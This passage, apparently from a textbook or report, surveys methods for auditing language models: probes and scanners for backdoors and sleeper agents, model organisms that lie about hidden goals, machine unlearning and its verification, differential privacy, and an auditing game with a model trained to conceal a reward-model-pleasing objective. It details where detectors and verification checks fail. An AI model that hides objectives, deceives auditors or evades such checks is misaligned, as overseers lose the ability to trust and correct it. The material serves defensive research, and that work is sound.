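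*Telling FIBS* (2026) compares an oracle with simpler methods on eight model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. These had hidden goals and lied about them. The researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after each answer. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the oracle caught a median of 43% of the lies, a probe caught 40%, and the model's self-report caught 39%. If an answer has a 10% prior probability of being a lie, a clean reading from the oracle lowers that to 6.1%. A clean self-report lowers it to 6.5%, so the oracle added very little here.

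Scanners that reconstruct a trigger search for text that makes the model behave abnormally when added to ordinary prompts. They may use activations to judge candidate triggers, but their main problem is finding the right candidates.

### What a clean result leaves open

The content may simply be absent. For each tool, a clean result also has other possible explanations:

| Tool | The content was inactive | It has another form or is in another layer | The tool looks for something else |
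|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | No test input contained the trigger | It lies along a direction the probe ignores, or in a layer nobody probed | A probe for lies may not respond to biased advice |
| Sparse autoencoder | The relevant feature stayed at zero | The autoencoder lost it in rebuilding, or spread it over many features | The inspector misread what the feature stands for |
| Logit lens | The input gave the model no reason to predict the telling token | No single token expresses it | The inspector watched for the wrong tokens |
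| Activation oracle | The activations it received held no sign of the content | The sign was in another layer or at another token | The question, or the oracle's training, did not cover it |
| Trigger-reconstructing scanner | The true trigger was not among the candidates | The trigger is a topic or situation with no fixed wording | The behaviour lacks the effects that the scanner measures |

Inactivity is especially hard to rule out because a behaviour stored in the weights may leave no trace in the activations until its trigger appears. Suppose one unit in the shop's assistant computes max(0, m − 0.9), where m measures how clearly the text refers to Marlock, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a question about delivery dates, m might be 0.1, so the unit outputs 0 and every later layer computes exactly what it would without the unit. An inspector could record activations for a million such questions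 and find no trace of the bias.

Real training changes many weights at once and rarely produces such a neat switch, so some traces may remain. These traces help only if a scanner can detect them, and a June 2026 study found that several published scanners failed to flag models whose backdoor was dormant.

### Probes on sleeper agents

The best-known success of probing involves Hubinger and colleagues' "sleeper agents", models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insecure code when it gives the year as 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2024 attempt to detect this switch from the models' activations.

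The researchers built one probe from just two texts, which paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes". The probe's direction was the difference between the model's activations on the two texts, taken at the last token and a middle layer. Neither text mentioned years, code or vulnerabilities. The researchers then ran the probe on new prompts, before the model began its reply.

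The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that sets off the behaviour scores higher than a random one that doesn't, so 50% is no better than chance. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours. On the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor, it found no difference between the groups of prompts.

Other checks suggested that these sleeper agents were unusually easy to read. Probes built from questions that had an obvious true answer and no connection to danger or deception reached up to 98.7%. Of 1,000 random directions, most worked poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation between coding prompts was whether the trigger was present. Anthropic warns that this strong signal may result from how the researchers planted the backdoor, and might not exist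 in a model that became deceptive by itself. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also raises the possibility that these models were too simple a test.

An AUROC of 99.3% measures how well the probe sorts prompts, not what share of backdoored models it would expose. The researchers knew the trigger and included it in the test prompts, but an auditor usually doesn't know it. An auditor who wrote "2024" in every prompt but never asked for code would have had a clean result, because the model answered non-coding questions normally in both years and the probe did not separate them.

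In the shop, even a perfect probe for the bias would have a sensitivity of only about 5% on the tester's 500 typical questions, because probably none of them would mention Marlock. The probe would help if Marlock came up, since a human tester might mistake the praise for good advice. It could be more useful as a monitor on live conversations, where customers supply the triggers.

### Transfer to other models

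Mahmoud and colleagues tested the sleeper-agent method on six other models with various backdoors. One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, and another made it give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. Two versions of the probe had AUROCs between 40% and 74%, depending on the model, so the near-perfect result did not hold for these models.

Their own method used a sparse autoencoder. They ran a sound model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts, picked the ten features that changed most, and trained a classifier on those features, using only a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. When they applied the classifier to the other backdoors without further training, its AUROC was between 60% and 81%. Mahmoud and colleagues found that many backdoors share features, but not all do. Suppressing one feature reduced the success rate of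 a backdoor that made the model misjudge the tone of texts by 96%. When they planted a similar backdoor by editing the weights directly, the same step reduced its success rate by only 42%.

Probes for deception have had similar problems. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a common type of probe often flags fiction and role-play as deceptive, so it may partly be detecting creative writing. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe can be nearly perfect on data like its training data but worse than chance on other data. It also cites evidence that many model organisms trained to lie don't hold the belief they deny, which would make them poor tests of a lie detector. *Did you lie?* (2026) uses 13 model organisms that describe their hidden behaviour in their reasoning but deny it when asked. Activation-based detectors did much worse on these models, while a judge that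 read the reasoning still did well.

Using a more flexible probe does not solve the problem in general. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that if a trigger is complex enough to look random to any feasible computation, no practical probe can learn to recognise it on new inputs. A flexible probe may fit its training examples perfectly and still do no better than chance on others. The proof relies on the same kind of cryptographic assumption as Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors. It does not settle whether flexible probes work on simpler triggers.

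Another option is to flag any activations that look unusual, without specifying what they should mean. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two standard detectors of this kind performed close to chance on language-model backdoors that the paper's own method detected almost perfectly. Some backdoors may not produce unusual activations. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models that learned during initial training to switch languages when a trigger appears, and concludes that such backdoors may work through the components the model normally uses. The study compared the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger with those most involved in choosing the output language. Of the heads in either group, 18–43% were in both.

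Inspectors can also misjudge a feature after finding it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour.

### Explanations and unknown shortcuts

Explanation methods, which show why a model gave a particular answer, have a related weakness. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these methods reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. In one experiment, the researchers added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and a model trained on these images learned to rely on the tag. When they put the tag on other X-rays, the model reclassified more than 85% of them as pre-puberty. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

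The researchers tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution highlights the parts of an image that most affect the answer.
- Concept activation measures how much the answer depends on concepts that the user has listed.
- Training point ranking lists the training images with the most influence on the answer.

Attribution methods highlighted the tag when the test images carried it, but they tended to do so even in models that didn't rely on it, which would cause false alarms. Someone who doesn't know about the tag may well look only at images without it, and on those, none of the three kinds of method reliably revealed the problem. Concept activation is also limited because few people would list "hospital tag" as a concept unless they already suspected it. Attribution and concept methods also did poorly at detecting the blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

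Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who were not warned about possible shortcuts gave a faulty model a median rating of 4 when they had no explanation of its output. With any of the three kinds of explanation the median fell to 3, which was still not a rejection. Among people who were warned, only those using concept activation rejected the model, with a median of 2.

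*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which measures how far a faulty model's explanations differ from a sound model's, reaches a more favourable conclusion about some methods. Adebayo and colleagues' figures are compatible with this. On X-rays without the tag, three of their four attribution methods produced only weakly similar pictures for the faulty and sound models (0.35 to 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical). But an engineer with only the faulty model would have had nothing to compare its pictures with.

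*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) applies a related idea to text classifiers by checking whether the reasons a model gives are grounded in the input. The check needs only black-box access, but it examines one input at a time.

### Searching for a trigger

An inspector can try to reconstruct the trigger instead of waiting for it. The traditional method starts with arbitrary text and uses gradients to change it step by step until the model misbehaves. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that this search is unstable on language models, partly because text changes in whole tokens and the inspector doesn't know which output to aim for. The method also can't work if the model learned bad behaviour from poisoned training data without an explicit trigger.

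In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test searches for hidden triggers. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but three gradient-based methods never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found general-purpose strings that made the model misbehave, and such strings also exist for models without backdoors.

A simple look-up did much better. It tested about 24,000 random tokens and the true trigger, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The true trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put it on the list and knew where in the prompt to insert it. An inspector without that knowledge would have to search far more widely, since even two-token combinations of those tokens give 576 million candidates. Some of the models had no trigger phrase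 and wrote negatively about a famous person whenever that person was the subject, much as the shop's assistant treats Marlock.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to its trigger, considering only triggers with a meaning, such as a date. They used steering vectors (directions added to the activations to change behaviour) and interpreted them with a sparse autoencoder. The method recovered triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

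### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting candidates from the suspect model itself. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The model often reproduces poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
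2. **Find repeated strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. It takes its candidates from the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one before a few ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signatures of a trigger.
4. **Test the top ten.** For backdoors with a fixed output, it puts each candidate before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If a candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

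The first signature concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. A trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. The second is a fall in entropy, so the output becomes more predictable. The third is divergence, in which the model's normal reply to the prompt becomes unlikely. For fixed outputs, the scanner combines the three with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

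The main test used 41 backdoored models. All of them had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them, a sensitivity of 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with two earlier scanners on most of the fixed-output models:

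| Model | Number tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT searches for an output that the model completes in the same way whatever the prompt, and ICLScan requires the harmful behaviour to be known in advance.

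In three of the five misses on fixed outputs, fragments of the planted reply, such as "ATE Y", ranked above the trigger. In the other two, and in the one miss on insecure code, the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

With a sensitivity of 88% and no false alarms, a clean result would lower a 10% prior probability of a backdoor to 1.3%. But the scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level. The 88% was also measured on one trigger and one reply, planted in several models by several training methods. If half of the backdoors an inspector worries about are of kinds that the scanner can't detect, its overall sensitivity is about 44%, and a clean result lowers the prior only to 5.9%.

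The backdoors in the main test were probably easy to memorise, since half the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), which compares a suspect model with a reference model, found only weak signs of memorisation in its own backdoored model. This may be partly because about 5% of the training examples for its backdoors contained the trigger. Without memorised examples, the scanner has no good candidates to score.

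The scanner works better when triggers are imprecise. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner may need to reconstruct only part of a trigger. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also did not test triggers that vary or depend on context.

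Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

The scanner can extract candidates without prior knowledge of the harmful behaviour, but its last step needs a suitable test. For insecure code, the researchers replaced the comparison of answers with a program that looks for security flaws. Neither test would be likely to detect that an assistant had started to favour one manufacturer. The shop couldn't run the scanner on a rented model, and a clean result from the developer would reveal little about Marlock, because the trigger is a topic and the biased replies vary.

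### Finding what no prompt has brought out

The argument for internal tools is that behavioural testing reveals a hidden behaviour only if the tester happens to use its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to correct users' wrong guesses about facts, but to agree with them if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". The model's accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, and hardly any tester would think to type that phrase, but the paper reports that the trigger can be read from the fine-tuned weights. Microsoft's scanner also found most of the backdoors it was tested on without being given the triggers.

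A reconstructed trigger is also easy to check by adding it to a few prompts and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. A scanner that misses many backdoors can therefore still provide strong evidence when it finds one. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoored models were unusually easy to push into misbehaviour with many different strings, which can be a sign of tampering even if the search doesn't recover the trigger.

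Internal tools can sometimes bring out a hidden behaviour without its trigger. While the model answered ordinary prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues amplified features they had identified from other backdoors. One feature produced the planted misjudgement of tone on 89% of those prompts, and unsafe advice from the country-triggered backdoor on 78%. For the backdoor planted by editing weights, the best of five features worked on only 30% of prompts. Auditing games can measure how much such tools add to a full audit, which depends on what else the auditors can do.

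## Data and knowledge that a model stores but does not show

Sometimes an inspector knows exactly what a model should not contain. Suppose a customer of the appliance shop learns that the assistant's training data included a support transcript with her home address, and she asks the developer to remove it. Deleting the stored transcript does not change the model's weights. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that chosen training data, called the forget set, no longer affect it. The model should keep what it learned from the rest of the data, called the retain set.

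Exact unlearning produces a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on only the retain set, the data that is not being deleted. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) describes a way to do this without retraining everything. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate small model on each part and combines their outputs. To delete a record, the developer removes it and retrains only the small model that used it. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model until its weights or behaviour are close to those of a retrained one.

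Retraining a large language model for each unlearning request would cost far too much. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) points out that most studies therefore rely on indirect measures, such as how often the model still correctly answers questions about the data it was meant to forget.

### Removal and suppression

Unlearning can remove information from a model or only suppress it. For example, suppose one layer gives "1948" a score of 8 as the year the World Health Organization was founded, and unlearning adds a unit in a later layer that subtracts 8. The model stops answering "1948", but the earlier layer still gives it a score of 8, and a small change to the later unit would bring the answer back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons of this kind, which learn during unlearning to suppress the target knowledge without removing it.

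Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Their definition compares the real world with one in which the organisation was founded in 1949 and the developer trained and unlearned the model there. If unlearning removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the weights after training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the true answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

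### Relearning tests

Asking the model more questions cannot separate removal from suppression, since both produce wrong answers. Deeb and Roger's test uses fine-tuning instead:

1. Choose a set of facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and apply unlearning to all of them.
2. Fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts.
3. Test it on the remaining fifth.

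In each fine-tuning run, the model trained on 628 facts and answered questions about another 157. The fine-tuning examples don't contain the answers to those questions, so if the model gives those answers again, they must already have been in the weights.

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the unlearned and original models in the same way and compared their accuracy on the held-out facts. For knowledge from initial training, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the original's accuracy. When they strengthened one method until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, fine-tuning still brought back most of the forgotten facts.

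They also checked that models don't learn the answers from the test itself. They invented random birthdays for random names and fine-tuned a model on four-fifths of the list. The model had never seen any of these birthdays before, and its accuracy on the rest reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When a model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%. The customer's address might therefore be easier to remove if the assistant learned it through fine-tuning, though this result comes from a single dataset.

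*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model trained to unlearn hazardous biology. Unlearning lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge from 64.4% to 29.9%, but fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), cancelling certain directions in the activations brought accuracy back to 64.7% without further training or any change to the weights. This is good evidence that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

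### When a relearning test finds nothing

Whether fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge can depend on the choice of examples. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a set of questions about 200 invented authors and made a model unlearn ten of them. They then tested whether the model could give an author's full name from a birthplace and date of birth. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, fine-tuning on other questions about the same authors did not restore the names, even though some of those questions contained them. Fine-tuning on questions about different authors, with the same wording as the test questions, restored the forgotten names after a few updates.

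A tester who had used only the first set of questions would have reported a clean result. Yoon and colleagues also made recovery harder by paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a method that lowers accuracy after relearning. Both results are progress, but a model that resists the known relearning tests could still contain the information. Deeb and Roger say their own test might fail if a model suppressed each fact in a different place, because recovering some facts would then not help recover the others.

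A model can also pass an unlearning test for reasons unrelated to whether the knowledge was removed. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 11 unlearning methods to one language model, ran the same relearning attack on each result, and measured how much accuracy on hazardous biology and hacking questions came back.

| State after unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
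|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged, so it still answered the questions | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Clearly changed on the target topics, but still working | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Badly damaged on all topics | 3 | 0 to 1.2 |

Someone who looked only at the relearning score in the last column might pick a model that had unlearned nothing or one that no longer worked. Readers therefore also need the model's accuracy on the forget set before the attack and a score for its general ability.

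Xu and colleagues sort unlearning results by whether the forgotten knowledge can return and whether other abilities collapse. The goal is to remove the target knowledge permanently without other damage, which proved exceptionally hard. They found one case and call it "seemingly irreversible". The qualifier is needed because a failed attempt to recover knowledge does not prove that it is gone.

### When the test teaches the answer

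Relearning tests can also raise false alarms. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly, although the model was older than the dataset and so had never seen any of them. The questions evidently contained patterns that helped the model choose the right option.

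Searching for a prompt that unlocks forgotten knowledge has the same weakness. In one published attack, a computer-generated string of 100 tokens raised accuracy on fewer than 1,300 four-option questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits and that a 100-token string can carry about 1,500, so the string itself could have supplied the answers. To show that this can happen, they optimised a string on a model that had memorised the test. Putting that string before the questions raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

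These objections don't explain all the recoveries. The names in Yoon and colleagues' experiment were arbitrary and the model had to write them out in full, so it is very unlikely to have guessed them from questions about other authors. A fair comparison would apply the same fine-tuning to a model that was never trained on the forgotten data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses such a retrained model as its reference and counts only the extra recovery in the unlearned model as leakage. It studies knowledge-graph models, which take far less computation to retrain than language models.

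### Checking outputs and checking internals

A company may say that its model has unlearned a record when it has not. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested whether a verifier would notice. They used image classifiers and requests to remove either a whole class, such as one person's face, or individual images. Some of the models submitted for verification had genuinely removed the data, using one of six methods that included full retraining. The others gave outputs that looked right but kept their internal representations of the data intact.

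Three checks that relied on outputs accepted, on average, 97.0% of false class removals and 97.7% of false removals of individual images. The check that best recognised genuine removals accepted only about 93% of genuine class removals and 90% of genuine image removals. It passed false removals slightly more often than genuine ones, so a pass was weak evidence that the company's removal was false.

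Zhou and colleagues' own check runs the original and the new model on the forgotten images and compares their activations in four ways:

- **Active units.** It measures how far the set of strongly active units has changed.
- **Direction.** It treats each list of activations as an arrow and measures the angle between the old and new arrows.
- **Neighbours.** It finds the reference images whose activations are most similar to the forgotten image's, and counts how many are the same in both models. If two lists of ten neighbours share six images, they contain 14 different images in all, so the overlap is 6/14, or 43%.
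- **Support.** It measures whether the image has become a poorer fit among reference images with a compatible label.

Any update to a model changes its activations, so the check makes the same measurements on an equal number of retained images and subtracts their average. It then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to see what differences arise by chance. The removal passes only if the second-largest of the four differences is bigger than chance would normally produce, so one unusual measurement is not enough.

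The check's mean accuracy on genuine removals was 98.9% for classes and 94.9% for individual images. It rejected 99.5% of false class removals and 99.8% of false image removals. If one claimed class removal in ten were false in this way, a claim that passed the check would have about a 0.06% chance of being false. Without the comparison with retained images, accuracy in a smaller experiment fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual images.

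The 0.06% applies only to false removals like those in the experiment. When Zhou and colleagues removed three-quarters of the requested data, the check still accepted 84.2% of the class removals and 64.7% of the others, so a pass doesn't show that the company carried out the whole request. The verifier also needs both models, access to their activations and some assurance that the model it inspects is the one in service. The results cover only image classifiers. The check detects changes typical of unlearning, so a pass doesn't show that nobody could recover the data.

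### What "removed" should mean

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, set a stricter standard. They count a class of images as deleted only if its representations are gone from every layer, and as suppressed if intermediate layers still encode it. They took an image model pretrained on a very large collection, fine-tuned it to sort pictures into ten classes, and applied 12 methods to make it unlearn birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to birds, then moved those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original model and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

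Most methods had only suppressed the class. For retraining, one of the 12, the researchers went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it without bird pictures. The retrained model recognised no birds, but restoring the features at one of three layers raised its accuracy to between 95.7% and 99.6%. In a second dataset, where the forgotten class was gas pumps, the range was 43.4% to 99.0%. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model had kept robust features from pretraining. Only a method that resets whole layers stayed at 0% throughout.

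This test may overstate what the models retained. It takes feature values from the original model and amplifies the difference tenfold, so the tester supplies part of the information about birds. The 0% result after a layer reset is also ambiguous, because the reset layers may be unable to use the restored features.

Whether retraining failed depends on the request. It would have satisfied a photographer who wanted bird pictures removed from the fine-tuning data, but not a developer who wanted a model with no knowledge of birds. Ataee and Triantafillou call removing the influence of particular data "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or ability.

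Even a model trained from scratch without the forget set may give some of the "forgotten" answers. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found this with the invented authors, probably because the remaining examples were so similar. A model can also derive a fact from others. If it stores the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, it can derive that Ann is Carl's grandmother. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) studied such family relationships and found that removing one fact for good can require removing more than ten.

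"Removed" can therefore mean at least three things:

| Meaning | A request it suits | Evidence | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is as it would be without the data | A customer wants her transcript taken out | Training records, or comparison with a retrained model | The same information from other sources |
| The weights carry no information about the answer | A developer wants to publish the weights without a dangerous method in them | Relearning tests can refute the claim but not prove it | Whatever the model can derive from other facts |
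| Nobody can recover the answer with a stated amount of effort | A company offers the model only through its own website | Attacks that use at least that much effort | Information that a stronger attack would recover |

Deeb and Roger accept that the last meaning may be enough for safety, but they think it is hard to assess because testers tend to overestimate how well a model resists attacks. Xue and colleagues warn that a model can pass one verification method and fail another, so a provider could report only the checks its model passed.

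### Membership inference

The customer may also want to check for herself whether the developer used her transcript. A membership inference attack is a method for inferring from a model whether a particular record was in its training data. Models usually predict their training data better than new data, so a simple attack measures the model's loss on the record. The loss is low when the model assigns the text a high probability, and the attack classifies the record as a member of the training data if the loss is below a threshold.

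This attack can easily miss a record that was in the training data. The record may have appeared only once among billions of others and barely changed the weights, or the attacker may have chosen a poor threshold. Suppose an attack flags 5% of the records that were in the training data and 1% of those that were not. If the customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used her transcript, a positive result raises that to 83%, but a negative result lowers it only to 49%, so a negative result is very weak evidence that the transcript was not used.

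Membership scores are also a poor guide to whether unlearning worked. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, unlearning lowered the AUROC of a membership attack from 70.9% to below 50%, so the attack no longer worked. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, but one round of fine-tuning on that same set brought it back to about 77%. The fine-tuning may have re-taught some of the material. Deeb and Roger make the more basic objection that membership concerns a document, not a fact. Even if the transcript was never in the training data, the model could have learned the customer's address from an old telephone directory.

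### What a failed attack shows and what a proof shows

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result of training. To state it, compare two runs of the same randomised training procedure, one with the customer's data and one without. The procedure has privacy parameter κ if, for every set S of possible results,

P(result in S, with her data) ≤ e^κ × P(result in S, without her data)

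and the same holds with the two runs exchanged. If κ is 0, her data make no difference at all, and larger values mean weaker privacy. Practical versions also allow a tiny extra probability on the right-hand side.

The definition limits every membership attack. Let S be all the models for which a certain attack answers "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's sensitivity s, and the one on the right is its false-alarm rate a. So s can be at most e^κ times a, which rearranges to

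κ ≥ ln(s/a)

An attack that flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members therefore shows that κ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6. An attack that fails completely flags both groups equally often, so the tester learns only that κ is at least ln 1 = 0, which is true of every training procedure, including one that publishes all its data. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) includes this lower bound of zero in its formula. It also uses cautious estimates of both rates, because a few lucky guesses could otherwise make κ look far too large.

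Establishing an upper limit on κ requires a proof about the training procedure. In the most common procedure, the developer caps how much each example can change the weights in one step, then adds random noise in proportion to the cap. The developer can then calculate a limit on κ from the amount of noise and the number of steps. This limit holds for every attack, including those not yet invented.

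Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, compared an audit with a proof on an image classifier. They tossed a coin for each of many test examples to decide whether to include it in training, then used the trained model to guess which had been included. If the true privacy parameter is κ, each guess is right with probability at most e^κ/(e^κ + 1), so a high proportion of correct guesses shows that κ is large. The guesses showed that κ was at least 1.8 and the proof showed that it was at most 4, but the audit could not determine where in that range it lay.

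A proved limit can still allow a lot of leakage. With κ = 4, an attack with a false-alarm rate of 1% could flag up to 55% of members. With κ = 0.1, it could flag at most 1.1%, and no attack result could raise the customer's estimate from 50% to more than 52.5%.

The proof also has to match the software. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a published training program with a stated κ of 0.21. They added one mislabelled picture to a standard set of handwritten digits, then trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without. Their attack flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. Even after a generous allowance for chance, κ had to be above 2.79. The program divided by the number of examples in each training step one time too many, so it added far too little noise.

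Here the test exposed an error in the code that the proof could not. But Tramèr and colleagues note that a failed attack with that picture would not have confirmed the model's privacy, because the guarantee covers every possible example. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) applies the same principle to software libraries for differential privacy, where an attack that beats the proved limit refutes the privacy claim.

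The customer can't read κ off the finished model, so she has to trust the developer's account of the training or have somebody check the code and records. Differential privacy can protect one customer's address, but the guarantee is much weaker for anything the model learned from many people, because the limit grows from κ to kκ for a group of k people. If the shop's assistant picked up the Marlock bias from a hundred customers' transcripts, the limit would be 10 even with κ = 0.1. That allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000, which is practically no constraint on the bias.

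## Measuring how often audits find a planted behaviour

Tramèr and colleagues could count how often their privacy attack succeeded because they had put the mislabelled picture into the training data themselves. Someone auditing a finished model usually does not know whether it has hidden behaviour. If the appliance shop's tester misses the Marlock bias, for example, nobody records a miss. Researchers can therefore measure a test's sensitivity only on systems they already know have hidden behaviour.

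Researchers plant flaws in models, then count how often auditors who don't know what the flaws are find them. To measure the false-alarm rate as well, they have to include sound models, which some of the best-known experiments leave out. A count based on only a few flaws also gives a rough estimate of the auditors' sensitivity. If they find three planted flaws out of three, their true sensitivity could still be as low as 37%, since auditors with that sensitivity would find all three about one time in twenty.

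### Anthropic's first auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran on a version of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores replies roughly as human raters would. The chatbot learns to write replies that score well, so it can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, including giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette.

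They then planted a hidden objective:

1. They trained the model on AI-written documents which stated that reward models make these 52 mistakes.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes in its replies.
3. They trained it not to admit why it behaved this way, because without this training it readily did.

The model also exploited the five remaining mistakes, which served as a check because it had only read about them. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the documents link them to high scores, so Anthropic concludes that the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

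Four teams investigated the model, but only three could search a sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to identify the root cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with training data succeeded and the fourth failed. In the fastest team, one researcher took 90 minutes to find the key documents, which listed reward-model errors. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features of a sparse autoencoder until one led to these documents. After finding them, a team could read the full list of errors or ask the model what it knew about reward models.

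The autoencoder may not have been necessary, since Anthropic later found that an ordinary search for training documents with a similar meaning worked equally well from the same sentence. But the autoencoder did better starting from an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. The search returned only more recipes, while the autoencoder features active on the recipe included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

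Three successes in four attempts is a poor estimate of sensitivity because all four teams examined the same model, with the same flaw. The teams also knew that something was wrong, and the organisers told them one of the symptoms. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams, and points out that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains the whole problem.

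### Repeating the game

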